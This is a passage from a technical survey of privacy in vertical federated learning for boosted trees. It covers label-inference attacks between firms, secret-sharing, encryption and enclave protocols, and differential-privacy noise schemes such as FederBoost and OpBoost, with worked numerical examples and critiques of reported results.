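A firm can infer another firm's labels by subtracting one gradient sum from another. In SecureBoost, the firm that knows whose gradients are in a sum can't decrypt it. When the labels are split between firms, one firm may be able to do both. Suppose the retailer holds the labels of A, B, E and G, and the bank holds those of C, D, F and H. To score its split points, the retailer asks the bank for the gradient sum of the bank's customers below each threshold. C is the only one of them below 300, and the sum is −0.5, so C defaulted.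 C and D are below 350, and their sum is 0. D's gradient is therefore +0.5, so D did not default. Encrypting the individual gradients doesn't prevent this, because the retailer uses the decrypted sums.

A firm can make the same subtraction between a node and one of its children. When buckets are large, the subtraction reveals only the mix of labels in each bucket, but near the bottom of a tree a bucket may hold just one or two customers.

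PIVODL restores the separation between the IDs and the decrypted sums. The firm that owns a feature knows the IDs but handles only encrypted sums, while another firm, picked at random, decrypts the sums without knowing the IDs. If these two firms pool their information, they can again subtract one sum from another to find one person's gradient. Firms also refuse to add up gradients for fewer than a set number of their customers, which was ten in the tests. This minimum would not be enough without the separation, because subtracting the sum for ten people from the sum for the same ten plus one more still reveals one person's gradient.

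The second leak comes from the leaf scores. Each firm has to update the predictions for the customers whose labels it holds, so the scores can't stay with one firm as they do in SecureBoost. In the example, a firm that knows which customers are in the left-hand leaf and receives its score of 0.857 can work out that the model now gives A, B and C a 70% chance of default. As the model adds trees, its predictions move closer to the true labels.

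Zhu and colleagues tested this by having each firm guess labels from the scores it had received. Without added noise, the guesses were correct for 68.75% of the records in a credit card dataset and 61.57% in a bank marketing dataset. The paper compares these figures with 50% for a coin toss. But the credit card data appear to be the same 30,000 records on which Cheng and colleagues' first tree was 78% accurate by predicting that nobody would default. If so, an attacker with no scores could have been more accurate by making the same prediction. The guesses may still have identified defaulters more often than chance would, but accuracy alone can't show that.

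The results with noise are even harder to use. Accuracy fell to between 14% and 41%, but with two possible labels, reversing guesses that are 14% accurate makes them 86% accurate. The paper is therefore wrong to treat the drop as proof that nothing leaked.

### Recent attacks and missing repeats

Work on label attacks in 2026 has concentrated on neural networks. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier attacks on embeddings succeeded mainly because the features happened to line up with the labels. When the task changed from recognising ten digits to telling odd from even, one attack's score fell from 86% to 17%. However, the scores were rescaled for the change in chance level, so a perfect odd-or-even attack would score only 20%, and 17% means that about 85% of the guesses were right. On street-number images, the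 same attack did fall to chance. ID2Graph faces a similar objection, but it outperforms clustering the attacker's own features, which shows that the lists add information. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) deals with the naming problem by trying different ways of assigning labels to clusters and comparing the resulting gradients with the real ones. It leaves out tree models, and under SecureBoost the passive party couldn't make this comparison because the gradients it receives are encrypted.

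Nobody seems to have independently replicated the tree attacks on current protocols. *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) describes ID2Graph as the attack based on branch assignments but does not rerun it, and the 2024 test of instance clustering came from the group that invented the attack. Nobody has compared the two attacks on the same data with the same metric, either. A bank that wants to know its exposure would have to run both on its own model, ideally with the number of trees it plans to use.

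## Hiding split points and branch assignments with cryptography or trusted hardware

The bank's guesses about spending and the retailer's guesses about defaults both rely on lists of which customers reached each node. Several protocols published since 2020 replace each list with a vector that has a 1 for every customer who reached the node and a 0 for everyone else. The parties keep the vector encrypted or in secret shares, so they can't see which customers reached the node and have to process every customer at every node.

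### One update of a hidden vector

Suppose the tree has split spend at 300 and the parties are working on the right-hand node, which holds D to H. The two shares of each entry add up to the entry modulo 11. (Real systems use a far larger modulus, such as 2⁶⁴ in *Privet*.)

| Customer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Retailer's share | 4 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 3 |
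| Bank's share | 7 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 9 |

The bank holds a 7 for A, who is outside the node, and a 7 for F, who is inside it.

The bank's age split now separates F, the youngest, from the rest. To form the older branch, the bank writes a 1 for everyone above its age threshold, whether or not they are in this node, which gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1). It sends the retailer a random share of each entry. Multiplying the two vectors entry by entry gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1), so the older branch contains D, E, G and H.

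Multiplying two shared numbers takes a Beaver triple: random numbers *a* and *b* and their product *c*, which the parties hold in shares before training starts. For customer D, both entries are 1. Let the retailer and the bank hold 7 and 5 for the node entry, and 6 and 6 for the age entry. The multiplication then runs as follows:

1. The parties take a triple with *a* = 4 (shares 1 and 3), *b* = 8 (shares 2 and 6) and *c* = 32, which is 10 modulo 11 (shares 9 and 1).
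2. They subtract *a* from the node entry and *b* from the age entry, working on shares, and reveal the results, 8 and 4. Because *a* and *b* are random, these numbers say nothing about D.
3. Each party computes 4 × its node share + 8 × its age share + its share of *c*. The retailer gets 85, which is 8 modulo 11. The bank also subtracts 8 × 4 and gets 37, which is 4.

The new shares, 8 and 4, add up to 12, which is 1 modulo 11, so D stays in the node. Neither party can tell, because the bank doesn't know whether D spends more than 300 and the retailer doesn't know D's age.

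The parties multiply the gradients by the vector in the same way, which sets the gradient of every customer outside the node to zero. Sums over all eight customers are therefore correct for the node. For "spend below 600" in the new node, A, B, C and F contribute 0, and D and E contribute 0.5 each.

The zeros add a lot of computation. SecureBoost processes each customer once per level, or five times for a tree with five levels of splits. With hidden vectors, the parties process every customer at each of the 31 nodes that such a tree can split.

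### The path from the root to a leaf

*An Efficient Learning Framework For Federated XGBoost Using Secret Sharing* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to any number of parties in a system called MP-FedXGB. A coordinator supplies the triples. Every party knows the shape of the tree, but only the owner of a split knows its feature and threshold.

The owner of a split also knows which customers fall on each side of its threshold. The root holds every customer, so if the retailer owns the root split, it knows the true branch assignment there. If it owns every split from the root down to a leaf, it knows exactly who is in that leaf. To prevent this, Xie and colleagues let only the label holder split the root, a rule they call First-Layer-Mask. The retailer's splits then apply to a group whose members it doesn't know.

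The mask weakens the retailer's guess less than this suggests. Suppose the bank splits the root on age, which separates F from the rest. The best cut for the other seven is again 300, which now divides the defaulters from the non-defaulters perfectly. The retailer learns that its cut at 300 was chosen and guesses, as before, that A, B and C share one label and D to H share the other, which is still right for seven of the eight.

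The rule reduced accuracy only slightly in a test with three trees, although the label holder had only 10% of the features. Xie and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. AUC fell from 0.841 to 0.826 in the worst of six comparisons and changed by less than 0.004 in the others.

One of MP-FedXGB's two other leaks comes from a shortcut for comparing gains. Division is slow on shares, so the parties put the gains of two candidates over a common denominator and compare them using only the signs of the numerator and denominator. The label holder sees the actual denominator, and a second party sees the actual numerator. Xie and colleagues argue that neither number is enough to infer anything sensitive.

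In the first tree, that argument fails for small groups. Suppose the retailer is the second party and knows that the parties are comparing its cuts at 300 and 600. The numerator is 18, and because every Hessian is 0.25, the retailer can work out the denominator, 14.77, from its own head counts. Only two patterns of labels fit these numbers, and one is the other with the labels swapped. In both, A, B and C share a label, G and H have the opposite one, and exactly one of D, E and F matches A, B and C. With thousands of customers on each side of a cut, the retailer would learn about the mix of labels instead of individuals.

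The other leak benefits the bank. *Privet* points out that the label holder in MP-FedXGB sees the predictions for all training customers. After the first tree, the bank would see a score of 0.857 for A, B and C and −0.667 for the others. Two leaves rarely have exactly the same score, so the bank can group the customers by leaf and recover much of the information hidden in the vectors.

### Sorting gradients without revealing the order

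*Large-Scale Secure XGB for Vertical Federated Learning* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) closes both of these leaks for two parties. Its protocol keeps the predictions, gradients, gains and leaf scores secret-shared throughout training and reveals only the winning split to its owner. The bank therefore can't match sums to groups of customers, and it never receives a readable total that would expose a tag hidden in a gradient. Both parties still know the tree's shape and who owns each node. If the retailer split the root, it also knows which customers went each way, since this design has no First-Layer-Mask.

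To sum secret-shared gradients, both parties have to add the shares of the same customers. If the retailer told the bank which customers to add for each cut, it would reveal their order by spend. In the basic version, SS-XGB, the retailer therefore secret-shares a 0/1 vector for every candidate split, and the parties multiply it by the gradients. For one of the paper's commercial datasets, with 140,410 training records, 23 features and the default of 33 buckets, these vectors contain about 107 million numbers per node.

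A faster version, CRP-XGB, rearranges the shared gradients into the retailer's order without showing that order to the bank:

1. A dealer draws a random order and a list of random numbers. It tells the retailer the order, and gives both parties shares of the list, once as drawn and once rearranged.
2. The retailer sends the bank instructions for turning the random order into the order by spend. The bank doesn't know the starting point, so the instructions tell it nothing.
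3. The bank sends the retailer its shares of the gradients minus its shares of the random numbers. The retailer can then compute all the gradients with random numbers subtracted, and sorts these masked values by spend.
4. Both parties apply the instructions to their shares of the rearranged list. Adding these to the masked values cancels the random numbers and leaves the gradients in order of spend, still in shares.

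The parties can now add up each bucket without exchanging more messages, so traffic no longer depends on the number of buckets and falls to about 13 million numbers per node. The dealer runs in trusted hardware and never sees either party's data.

The other fast version, HEP-XGB, works more like SecureBoost. The retailer receives encrypted gradients and sums them by bucket, but it subtracts a random number from each total before returning it. The bank decrypts a number that is meaningless on its own and keeps it as its share. For the same dataset, this takes about 282,000 ciphertexts per node, each much longer than a share.

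Both versions lost some accuracy. On the commercial dataset, the label holder's features alone gave an AUC of 0.799, and ordinary XGBoost on the combined features gave 0.843. The secure versions reached 0.829 and 0.830, losing more than a quarter of the gain from the partner's data. Fang and colleagues trace the loss to their approximation of the sigmoid, the function that turns a score into a probability. For a score of 4, the approximation gives 0.90 instead of 0.98. When they computed the sigmoid exactly, without protection, the AUC rose to 0.845.

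For prediction, each party marks the leaves that its own splits allow, as in Federated Forest, but secret-shares the marks. The parties multiply the marks and the shared leaf scores to get the prediction without either party seeing the path.

### Hiding the threshold from its owner

Pivot uses encrypted vectors instead of shared ones, which the parties can decrypt only together. At each node, the bank multiplies the encrypted vector by its labels, producing one encrypted vector for the node's defaulters and another for its other customers. The retailer adds up the entries on each side of its cuts to get encrypted class counts. The parties then turn the counts into shares by adding random numbers before decrypting them together, and compare the gains on shares. This slow stage processes only the counts for each candidate split, instead of data on every customer.

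For boosting, Wu and colleagues also encrypt the errors that each new tree has to correct, so the bank never sees the intermediate predictions that MP-FedXGB reveals to it.

Under the basic protocol, all parties see the winning split. The enhanced protocol uses private information retrieval to hide the threshold even from the party that owns it. Suppose the retailer's third cut, at 300, wins. The parties jointly produce seven encrypted numbers, one for each of the retailer's cuts: 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. For each customer, the retailer adds up the encrypted numbers for the cuts above that customer's spend. For C, these are the third to the seventh, which add up to 1, and for D, the fourth to the seventh, which add up to 0. The retailer ends up with the encrypted vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) and doesn't know which of its cuts produced it, so it can't work out who is in a leaf, even if it owns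 every split on the path.

The leaf labels stay encrypted as well, but the parties still see which feature each node uses and who owns it. Wu and colleagues say the parties could hide these too, by choosing among all of one party's split points or everyone's split points at once. They say this would make training much slower and the model harder to interpret.

To update the node's vector, the parties now have to multiply two encrypted numbers for every customer. Paillier can't do this directly, so they jointly decrypt a masked value for each customer. For 200,000 customers and a tree with 15 splits, that means about 3 million joint decryptions. Training one tree took about 12 hours, compared with 35 minutes for the basic protocol.

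Wu and colleagues also describe a version that guards against parties who don't follow the protocol. Each party commits to its data in advance and proves at each step, without revealing the data, that it computed correctly.

### Faster designs for several parties

*Privet* adapts Fang and colleagues' sorting method to any number of parties. Because each level of its trees has a single test, the parties choose one split per level instead of one per node. It also uses a better sigmoid approximation. On a credit dataset, it reached an AUC of 0.7433, compared with 0.7438 for unprotected training.

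Privet hides the branch assignments, the sums and the leaf scores, but every party learns the best bucket for each feature at each level, including features not used for the split. The buckets hold equal numbers of customers, so a party that sees "bucket 10 of 32" knows that about 31% of customers fall below the cut. At the first level, the retailer also learns which cut on each of its own columns best separates the labels. In the eight-customer example, it would learn that 300 is its best cut even if the split used the bank's age feature. The retailer could then group the customers as it does under SecureBoost.

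Researchers are still trying to reduce the overhead of processing every sample at every node. *SecureXGB* (Han, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a secret-sharing protocol for several parties that hides the samples by rearranging data in parallel, scores splits without division, and selects the best splits together.

### Scoring splits inside trusted hardware

The 2020 designs by Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos change SecureBoost only by moving the search for the best split into an enclave, a protected region of memory. In the N-TEE version, every party has an enclave. The bank's enclave sends encrypted gradients to the retailer's enclave, which decrypts them, scores all the retailer's cuts and returns only the best score. The bank's enclave then compares the parties' best scores and reports to the bank which split scored highest.

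In the 1-TEE version, only the bank has an enclave. The bank adds a random number to each gradient and sends the results to the retailer, which sums them by bucket. The retailer encrypts the sums and the lists of customers in each bucket so that only the enclave can read them. The enclave removes the random numbers, scores the cuts and reveals the best one.

The bank no longer sees the sums for losing candidates, which blocks the matching attack from the same paper. But the parties still exchange the ID lists in plaintext after each split, so the retailer can still run ID2Graph, and the bank can still compare splits to rank customers by spend. Anyone using this design to prevent label leakage would also need hidden vectors or another protection for the lists.

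The parties have to trust the hardware to isolate the enclave, even from the computer's own operating system, to encrypt anything the enclave stores outside itself, and to prove to the other parties which code is running (remote attestation). In 1-TEE, the enclave with the retailer's data is in the bank's own computer, so the retailer relies on the chip to protect that data from the bank.

Ghareh Chamani and Papadopoulos mention recent attacks on Intel's SGX and say their design works with any hardware that meets these conditions. Their enclaves read records in a fixed sequence, so the pattern of memory access reveals nothing. However, the published algorithm updates the best score only when it finds a better one, so an attacker who could observe that step would learn which candidates beat the earlier ones.

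### Time and traffic

The table shows reported costs. The tests used different computers, networks and models, so it can't rank the designs.

| Design | Records | Features | Model | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MP-FedXGB | 10,000 | 10 | 3 trees, depth 3 | About 50 seconds | Not measured |
| CRP-XGB | 140,410 | 23 | 1 tree | 5 s at 10 Gbps; 156 s at 100 Mbps; 857 s at 20 Mbps | Not reported |
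| HEP-XGB | 140,410 | 23 | 1 tree | 48 s at 10 Gbps; 151 s at 100 Mbps; 631 s at 20 Mbps | Not reported |
| Pivot, basic | 200,000 | 45 | 1 tree, depth 4 | 35 minutes | Not reported |
| Pivot, enhanced | 200,000 | 45 | 1 tree, depth 4 | About 12 hours | Not reported |
| Privet | 24,000 | 23 | 10 trees, depth 4 | 29 minutes at 100 Mbps | 11.8 GB |
| SecureBoost | 100,000 | 10 | Depth 3 | 1,697 seconds | 307 MB |
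| SecureBoost with N-TEE | 100,000 | 10 | Depth 3 | 314 seconds | 9 MB |
| SecureBoost with 1-TEE | 100,000 | 10 | Depth 3 | 323 seconds | 33 MB |

For the methods based on secret sharing, the network affects running time more than the processor does. With CRP-XGB, 100 trees would take about nine minutes between machines in one data centre and about a day over the 20 Mbps link, where delays were also longer and the machines had fewer processor cores. HEP-XGB sends less data than CRP-XGB but computes more, so it is slower on a fast network and faster on a slow one. Two banks in different cities should test the methods on their own connection before choosing.

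Several of these times are incomplete. Xie and colleagues simulated all the parties on one computer and didn't count communication, which usually takes most of the time in secret sharing. This weakens their estimate that MP-FedXGB takes 45 seconds where homomorphic encryption takes 599. Pivot's and Privet's figures exclude the time spent preparing random numbers before training. Pivot's tests ran on a local network, where an unprotected version took less than a minute.

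The trusted-hardware times exclude transmission. Most of the time saved comes from replacing Paillier with ordinary symmetric encryption, which needs far less computation. The packing in SecureBoost+ has since reduced the amount of Paillier computation, so the advantage over current software is probably smaller than in the table.

### What the finished model still reveals

Hiding the messages doesn't stop the attacks on released trees and predictions. The parties can limit what a released tree reveals about the training customers by adding differential privacy inside the secure computation, as Pivot (Wu et al.) describes. They generate the noise jointly in shares, so nobody knows it or can subtract it. They use part of the privacy budget to check whether a node has enough customers to split, part to choose the split and part to set the leaf label. If each of these steps uses a budget of ε,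 a tree of depth *h* uses 2(*h* + 1)ε. A tree of depth 4 with a total budget of 1 therefore has 0.1 for each step.

To choose a split privately, the parties draw one at random, with better splits more likely. Each split's probability is proportional to exp(ε × gain / 2Δ), where Δ is the most that one customer can change the gain. Wu and colleagues set Δ to 2. In the example, the cut at 300 improves the Gini score by 0.3 and the cut at 600 by 0.167. Multiplied by the number of customers, eight, these gains become 2.4 and 1.33, so with ε = 0.1 the cut at 300 is only 3% more likely to be chosen. With 10,000 customers in the same proportions, it would be chosen practically every time. But if 100 trees trained on all these customers had to share a total privacy budget of 1, each step would get ε = 0.001, and the cut at 300 would be only 1.4 times as likely as the cut at 600.

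Implementers should check the scale of the gain. Wu and colleagues define it as a fraction that never exceeds 1, but a Δ of 2 suits a gain multiplied by the number of customers in the node. With the fraction, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, no candidate split could be more than about 2.5% more likely to be chosen than another, so the tree would choose its splits almost at random however much data it had. They report no accuracy results for the private version.

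Newer work combines the two protections for neural networks. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (Jin, Rachuri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes input privacy, which secure computation provides, from output privacy, which requires differential privacy. In its method, clients send shares of their data to three servers, which update the part of the model that all parties share and add noise before releasing it. The clients do the rest of the training on unencrypted data, which avoids most of the overhead of secure computation. This division of work is hard to apply to trees because each split depends on the previous ones and on everyone's labels.

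The three servers must also belong to organisations that don't collude. The design assumes that every server follows the protocol and that at most one tries to learn from what it sees. Jin and colleagues expect companies to follow the protocol because breaking it would risk their reputation and legal penalties. Wu and colleagues object to such arrangements because it is hard to find suitable outside servers and to convince every party that those servers won't collude. A bank and a retailer that can't agree on a third operator would have to run the computation between themselves, as in Pivot.

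## Adding noise to feature values: local differential privacy and its accuracy cost

Secure computation can take hours, and an attacker can still infer private data from the finished model. A faster option is for the retailer to randomly alter its customers' data before the bank sees any of it. The bank can then train on the altered data without cryptography, but the model is less accurate. On 50,000 records with 15 features, Tian and colleagues trained 32 trees with FederBoost in 32 seconds, while Pivot needed about ten hours for a dataset of that size.

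Local differential privacy (LDP) measures how much the alteration hides. A random procedure *M* satisfies it with budget ε if, for any two values *v* and *v′* that a customer could have and any output *y*,

$$\Pr[M(v)=y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(v')=y]$$

Local differential privacy applies the general definition to two possible values for one person instead of two datasets, so the guarantee holds for each value the retailer sends, even if the bank knows everyone else's values. The retailer still sees what each customer actually spent. Forests with noisy leaf counts add noise once to each total, but here the retailer adds noise to every customer's value, and the errors add up.

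The limit also applies to everything the bank computes from the altered values, including thresholds, branch assignments and predictions for training customers. It does not cover new applicants unless the retailer alters their values too.

### Moving customers to the wrong bucket

In FederBoost (2020), the retailer sorts the customers by spend, divides them into *q* buckets of equal size, and moves some of them at random. Each customer stays in their bucket with probability e^ε/(e^ε + *q* − 1) and moves to each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + *q* − 1). The first probability is e^ε times the second, the largest ratio that LDP allows.

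With four buckets, the eight customers start as {A, B}, {C, D}, {E, F} and {G, H}. Each customer stays in its original bucket with probability 2.718/5.718 = 0.475 at ε = 1 and 54.6/57.6 = 0.948 at ε = 4.

This probability is also the attacker's chance of success. Suppose the bank initially considers all four buckets equally likely for a customer's spend. Its best guess is the bucket that the retailer reported, which is right 47.5% of the time at ε = 1 and 94.8% of the time at ε = 4. The table gives the probability for other numbers of buckets.

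| Buckets | Blind guess | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 48% | 71% | 95% |
| 16 | 6% | 15% | 33% | 78% |
| 50 | 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |

Tian and colleagues mainly use 16 buckets and ε = 4, which puts about 22% of customers in the wrong bucket. This protection is weak, because a bank that believes every report would be correct for about 78% of customers, compared with 6% if it guessed at random.

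The budget also covers only one feature at a time. Tian and colleagues call this element-level LDP, because it compares two records that differ in a single value. They argue that the parties already know which customers they share, so the noise only has to hide particular facts, such as whether someone has ever bought a dress. But the bank receives all the features. If the retailer supplies ten features at ε = 4 each, the budget for a customer's whole record is 40. If the retailer splits a total budget of 4 evenly across four features, each gets ε = 1, and with four buckets per feature, a customer's value stays in the correct bucket with probability 0.475.

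The total ε matters most when features are related. Suppose the retailer also sends the number of purchases, and every customer is in the same bucket for both features. With ε = 1 for each, when the two reports agree, the bank's guess is right 71% of the time, the same as with a single report at ε = 2. The bank gains the same advantage if the retailer sends the same spending data again next year with fresh noise. FederBoost avoids this repetition within one project because the retailer sends its buckets only once.

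### What misplaced customers do to a split

Suppose the noise moves A, the lowest spender, to the top bucket and H, the highest, to the bottom one. The bank now sees {B, H}, {C, D}, {E, F} and {A, G}. Each bucket contains one defaulter and one non-defaulter, so its gradients add up to zero. Every cut between buckets therefore has a gain of zero, compared with 0.533 for the best cut without the noise. Misplacing these two customers makes spend appear useless, so the bank would split on age.

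With only eight customers, the result depends mostly on chance. All eight stay in their true buckets 65% of the time at ε = 4, but only 0.3% of the time at ε = 1. With thousands of customers, the effect of the noise is more regular. Each reported bucket mixes customers who belong there with customers from other buckets, so the buckets' default rates move towards the average. The differences between them are multiplied by (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + *q* − 1). With four buckets, 93% of each difference remains at ε = 4 and 30% at ε = 1. With 16 buckets, 77% and 10% remain.

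The gain depends on the square of the gradient sums, so it falls faster than the sums do. With 16 buckets, a cut at the root keeps about 59% of its gain at ε = 4 and about 1% at ε = 1. All cuts on one feature shrink by the same factor, so in a large dataset the best cut on spend usually stays the same. But the bank's own features have no noise, so a weak cut on age can beat a strong one on spend. Li and colleagues saw this when they tested OpBoost. The label holder chose fewer of its partner's split points as the privacy budget fell.

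Even when the bank picks the right cut, some customers end up on the wrong side of it. For a cut in the middle of four buckets, this happens to 3.5% of customers at ε = 4 and 35% at ε = 1. Later splits then work on groups that include these misplaced customers, and groups near the bottom of the tree have too few customers for the errors to average out.

### How much accuracy FederBoost loses

Tian and colleagues tested the noise on two credit datasets and SUSY, a particle physics dataset. They used 20 trees of three layers for the credit data and 60 trees of four layers for SUSY. The table shows the AUC, in percent, on the third of each dataset held out for testing.

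| Dataset | Records | Ordinary XGBoost | FederBoost, 16 buckets, no noise | FederBoost, 16 buckets, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit 1 | 150,000 | 86.10 | 85.85 | 85.70 |
| Credit 2 | 30,000 | 78.04 | 77.65 | 77.27 |
| SUSY | 290,000 | 87.37 | 87.10 | 86.69 |

The noise reduces performance by 0.15 to 0.41 points, about as much as the coarse buckets do. These losses are small, but they come from a setting where most customers are in the right bucket. Tian and colleagues plot the results for other privacy budgets but don't give the numbers.

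Later tests were less favourable. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues compared FederBoost with their own method, using a privacy budget of 1 for the passive party. FederBoost's AUC was highly unstable and did not reliably improve with more trees. Qian and colleagues, also in 2025, used 50 buckets and varied the probability that a customer stays in the right one. As that probability rose, the model became more accurate and varied less between runs. With 50 buckets, keeping 78% of customers in the right bucket requires a privacy budget of about 5.2 for each feature.

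### Noise that takes account of distance

FederBoost's noise moves customers between buckets regardless of distance, so someone who leaves the lowest bucket is as likely to land in the highest as in the next one up. Li and colleagues calculated how often this kind of noise preserves the order of two customers with values between 1 and 100. At ε = 0.1, it did so just under half of the time, however far apart the values were, which is about as often as a random shuffle would. At ε = 1, the figure rose to only 51% for the most distant pairs.

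OpBoost (2022) uses distance-based LDP, which lets values become easier to tell apart as the distance between them grows. For two values *x* and *x′* that are at most *t* apart,

$$\Pr[M(x)=y] \le e^{t\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y]$$

Here ε is a budget per unit of distance between values. Li and colleagues justify this with the example of an employee who doesn't mind others knowing that the boss earns more, but does mind being compared with colleagues. The argument is weaker for other features, such as debt. Someone who owes a lot may care little whether a bank can tell a debt of 40,000 from one of 45,000, but care a great deal whether it can tell 40,000 from nothing.

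OpBoost first converts every feature to whole numbers on a common scale, so that a unit means something comparable for each. In the tests of tree models, the scale ran from 1 to 10. If it covers spends from 120 to 950, the eight customers get the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10, which preserves their order. But one extreme value can ruin the conversion. If H spent 95,000, A would get 1, everyone from B to G would get 2, and the cut at 300 would no longer be possible. Buckets that each hold the same number of customers don't have this problem. To avoid it, a retailer using OpBoost would have to cap large values or convert percentiles instead of amounts.

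Li and colleagues propose three ways to add the noise. Global mapping replaces a value *x* with a value *o* drawn from the whole scale with probability proportional to e^(−ε|*x* − *o*|/2), so values near *x* are the most likely. The table shows what happens to customer D's value, which is truly 4. The last column gives the privacy budget for the two ends of the scale, which are nine units apart.

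| ε per unit | D keeps the value 4 | D ends up at 3, 4 or 5 | Budget between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| 0.08 | 11% | 32% | 0.72 |
| 0.64 | 20% | 50% | 5.8 |
| 1.28 | 33% | 68% | 11.5 |
| 2.56 | 57% | 88% | 23 |

Local mapping divides the scale into partitions and moves a value only within its own. With two values per partition, C and D share the partition of 3 and 4, and at ε = 0.08 each lands on either number with a probability close to one half. The bank can hardly tell which of them spends more, but it knows that both are in the second fifth of the scale because the noise never moves a value out of its partition. Li and colleagues acknowledge that values in different partitions can be distinguished. The retailer would reveal nearly as much by sending only each value's partition, without noise.

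Adjustable mapping lies between the two. It first picks a partition, favouring near ones, and then a value inside it, with a separate privacy budget for each step. Li and colleagues give the example of age groups divided at 30 and 60. A change from 20 to 25 keeps a person in the same group, but a change from 28 to 33 does not. Giving the first step more of the budget keeps more people in their own group and makes their exact ages harder to guess, but it also makes it easier to tell which group they are in. In the tests, this helped when ε was below 2.56. Above that, it was better to give more to the second step.

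### The 60% result

OpBoost's main result is for a classification task at ε = 0.08, where accuracy was 87% without protection, 60% with OpBoost and close to 10% with ordinary LDP. Li and colleagues don't name the dataset when they give these figures, but it is almost certainly Pen-digits, their only task with more than two classes. Pen-digits has about 11,000 handwritten digits and 16 numerical features. Random guessing among ten digits is right about 10% of the time, so the model trained with ordinary LDP did about as well as chance.

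The comparison favours OpBoost because the two budgets mean different things. A budget of 0.08 limits every pair of values under ordinary LDP, but only neighbouring values under distance-based LDP, where the limit for the two ends of the scale is 0.72, nine times as much. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compare the two under the same guarantee. They don't report a test of ordinary LDP with a budget of 0.72, which would have been a closer comparison. With XGBoost and a budget of 1.28, ordinary LDP kept 78% of the unprotected model's accuracy on these digits.

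The 60% also seems to depend on test records that kept their true values. At ε = 0.08, global mapping leaves a value almost random, and 16 features with that much noise contain at most about 0.15 bits of information about a record. Identifying one of ten digits correctly 60% of the time requires about 1.1 bits. A model can learn from such data because the errors average out over thousands of training records, but it can't classify a single equally noisy record that accurately. If the bank scored new applicants on noised values from the retailer, its accuracy at this budget could not exceed about 26%.

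With XGBoost, ε = 0.08 and partitions of two, local mapping kept 99% of the unprotected model's accuracy on the digits, compared with 56% for global mapping and 63% for the best version of adjustable mapping. But local mapping gives the bank the correct partition for every value, which is all a tree needs for most of its splits.

### Adult and the industrial test

On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, noise seemed to do little harm to ordinary gradient boosting. But Li and colleagues point out that more than 75% of the records have the same label, so a model that always predicts that label is right more than 75% of the time.

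In Li and colleagues' test on Adult, XGBoost with global mapping reached 59% of the unprotected model's accuracy at ε = 0.08 with partitions of two. Qian and colleagues' XGBoost models were 84% accurate on Adult without noise. If Li and colleagues' unprotected model was similar, the noise cut its accuracy to about 50%, far worse than always predicting the more common label. The label holder also had ten of the 14 features without noise, so it would have done better to ignore its partner's four.

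The industrial test used a dataset of 293,600 records with 38 numerical and 262 categorical features. The task was to predict a number, so Li and colleagues divided the model's mean squared error by that of a model trained on unaltered data. A ratio of 1 means the noise did not increase the error.

| ε per unit | Global mapping | Adjustable mapping, more budget for partitions | Local mapping, partitions of two | Ordinary LDP |
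|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 5.27 | 5.12 | 0.957 | 5.77 |
| 1.28 | 4.79 | 4.30 | 0.951 | 6.15 |
| 2.56 | 1.002 | 1.015 | 0.952 | 6.15 |

At ε = 0.64, global mapping was only slightly better than ordinary LDP, and its error was more than five times that of the unprotected model. At ε = 2.56, the accuracy loss almost vanished, but most of the protection was gone too. The budget between the highest and lowest values is then 23, which allows an output to be up to e^23, or about ten billion, times as likely for one as for the other. The mechanism stays below that limit, but it still makes some outputs 100,000 times as likely for the highest value as for the lowest. For a customer in the middle of the scale, the reported value is within one step of the true value 88% of the time. Li and colleagues advise practitioners to set ε below 1, or even 0.1. In this test, global mapping didn't give a useful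 model at any budget in that range.

Local mapping had a lower error than the unprotected model at every privacy budget. Li and colleagues suggest that a little randomness reduces overfitting, which may be true. But the result doesn't show that privacy can be protected without losing accuracy, because local mapping leaves every value in its correct fifth of the scale. With ordinary LDP, the error rose as the noise fell, which suggests that something other than the amount of noise caused part of the error, perhaps the way this method rescales the values.

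### Noise on the gradients

FederBoost and OpBoost keep the labels at the bank and alter the retailer's features. In a protocol like SecureBoost, the bank could instead add noise to the gradients it sends the retailer, rather than encrypting them. Before the first tree, flipping a customer's label changes the gradient by 1, between −0.5 and +0.5. To hide this change with ε = 1 and a failure probability of 0.001, the standard method adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 3.8 to every gradient.

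For a group of 1,000 customers, the noise in the gradient sum has a standard deviation of about 120, while the sum can reach 500 if everyone has the same label, so the retailer can still find strong splits. For 50 customers, the standard deviation is about 27 and the largest possible sum is 25, so the noise hides even a perfect split. Accuracy therefore drops first at the lower levels of a tree, where groups are smaller. The bank also has to send new gradients for every tree, so it must divide its privacy budget among the trees and add more noise to each tree's gradients.

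FEVERLESS (Wang, Ersoy and colleagues, 2022) is for several organisations that each hold some of the labels, the setting that Zhu and colleagues studied in PIVODL. It combines differential privacy with secure aggregation, in which each pair of parties agrees on a random number that one adds to its total and the other subtracts. These numbers cancel in the sum of all the totals, so only that sum is readable. When the bank holds all the labels, there is nothing to aggregate, and Zhang and colleagues point out that FEVERLESS then amounts to adding noise directly to the gradients. They didn't run FEVERLESS, but when they tested direct noise, the model's AUC fluctuated considerably and didn't improve with more trees, even at ε = 8.

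### Noise that cancels in the right sum

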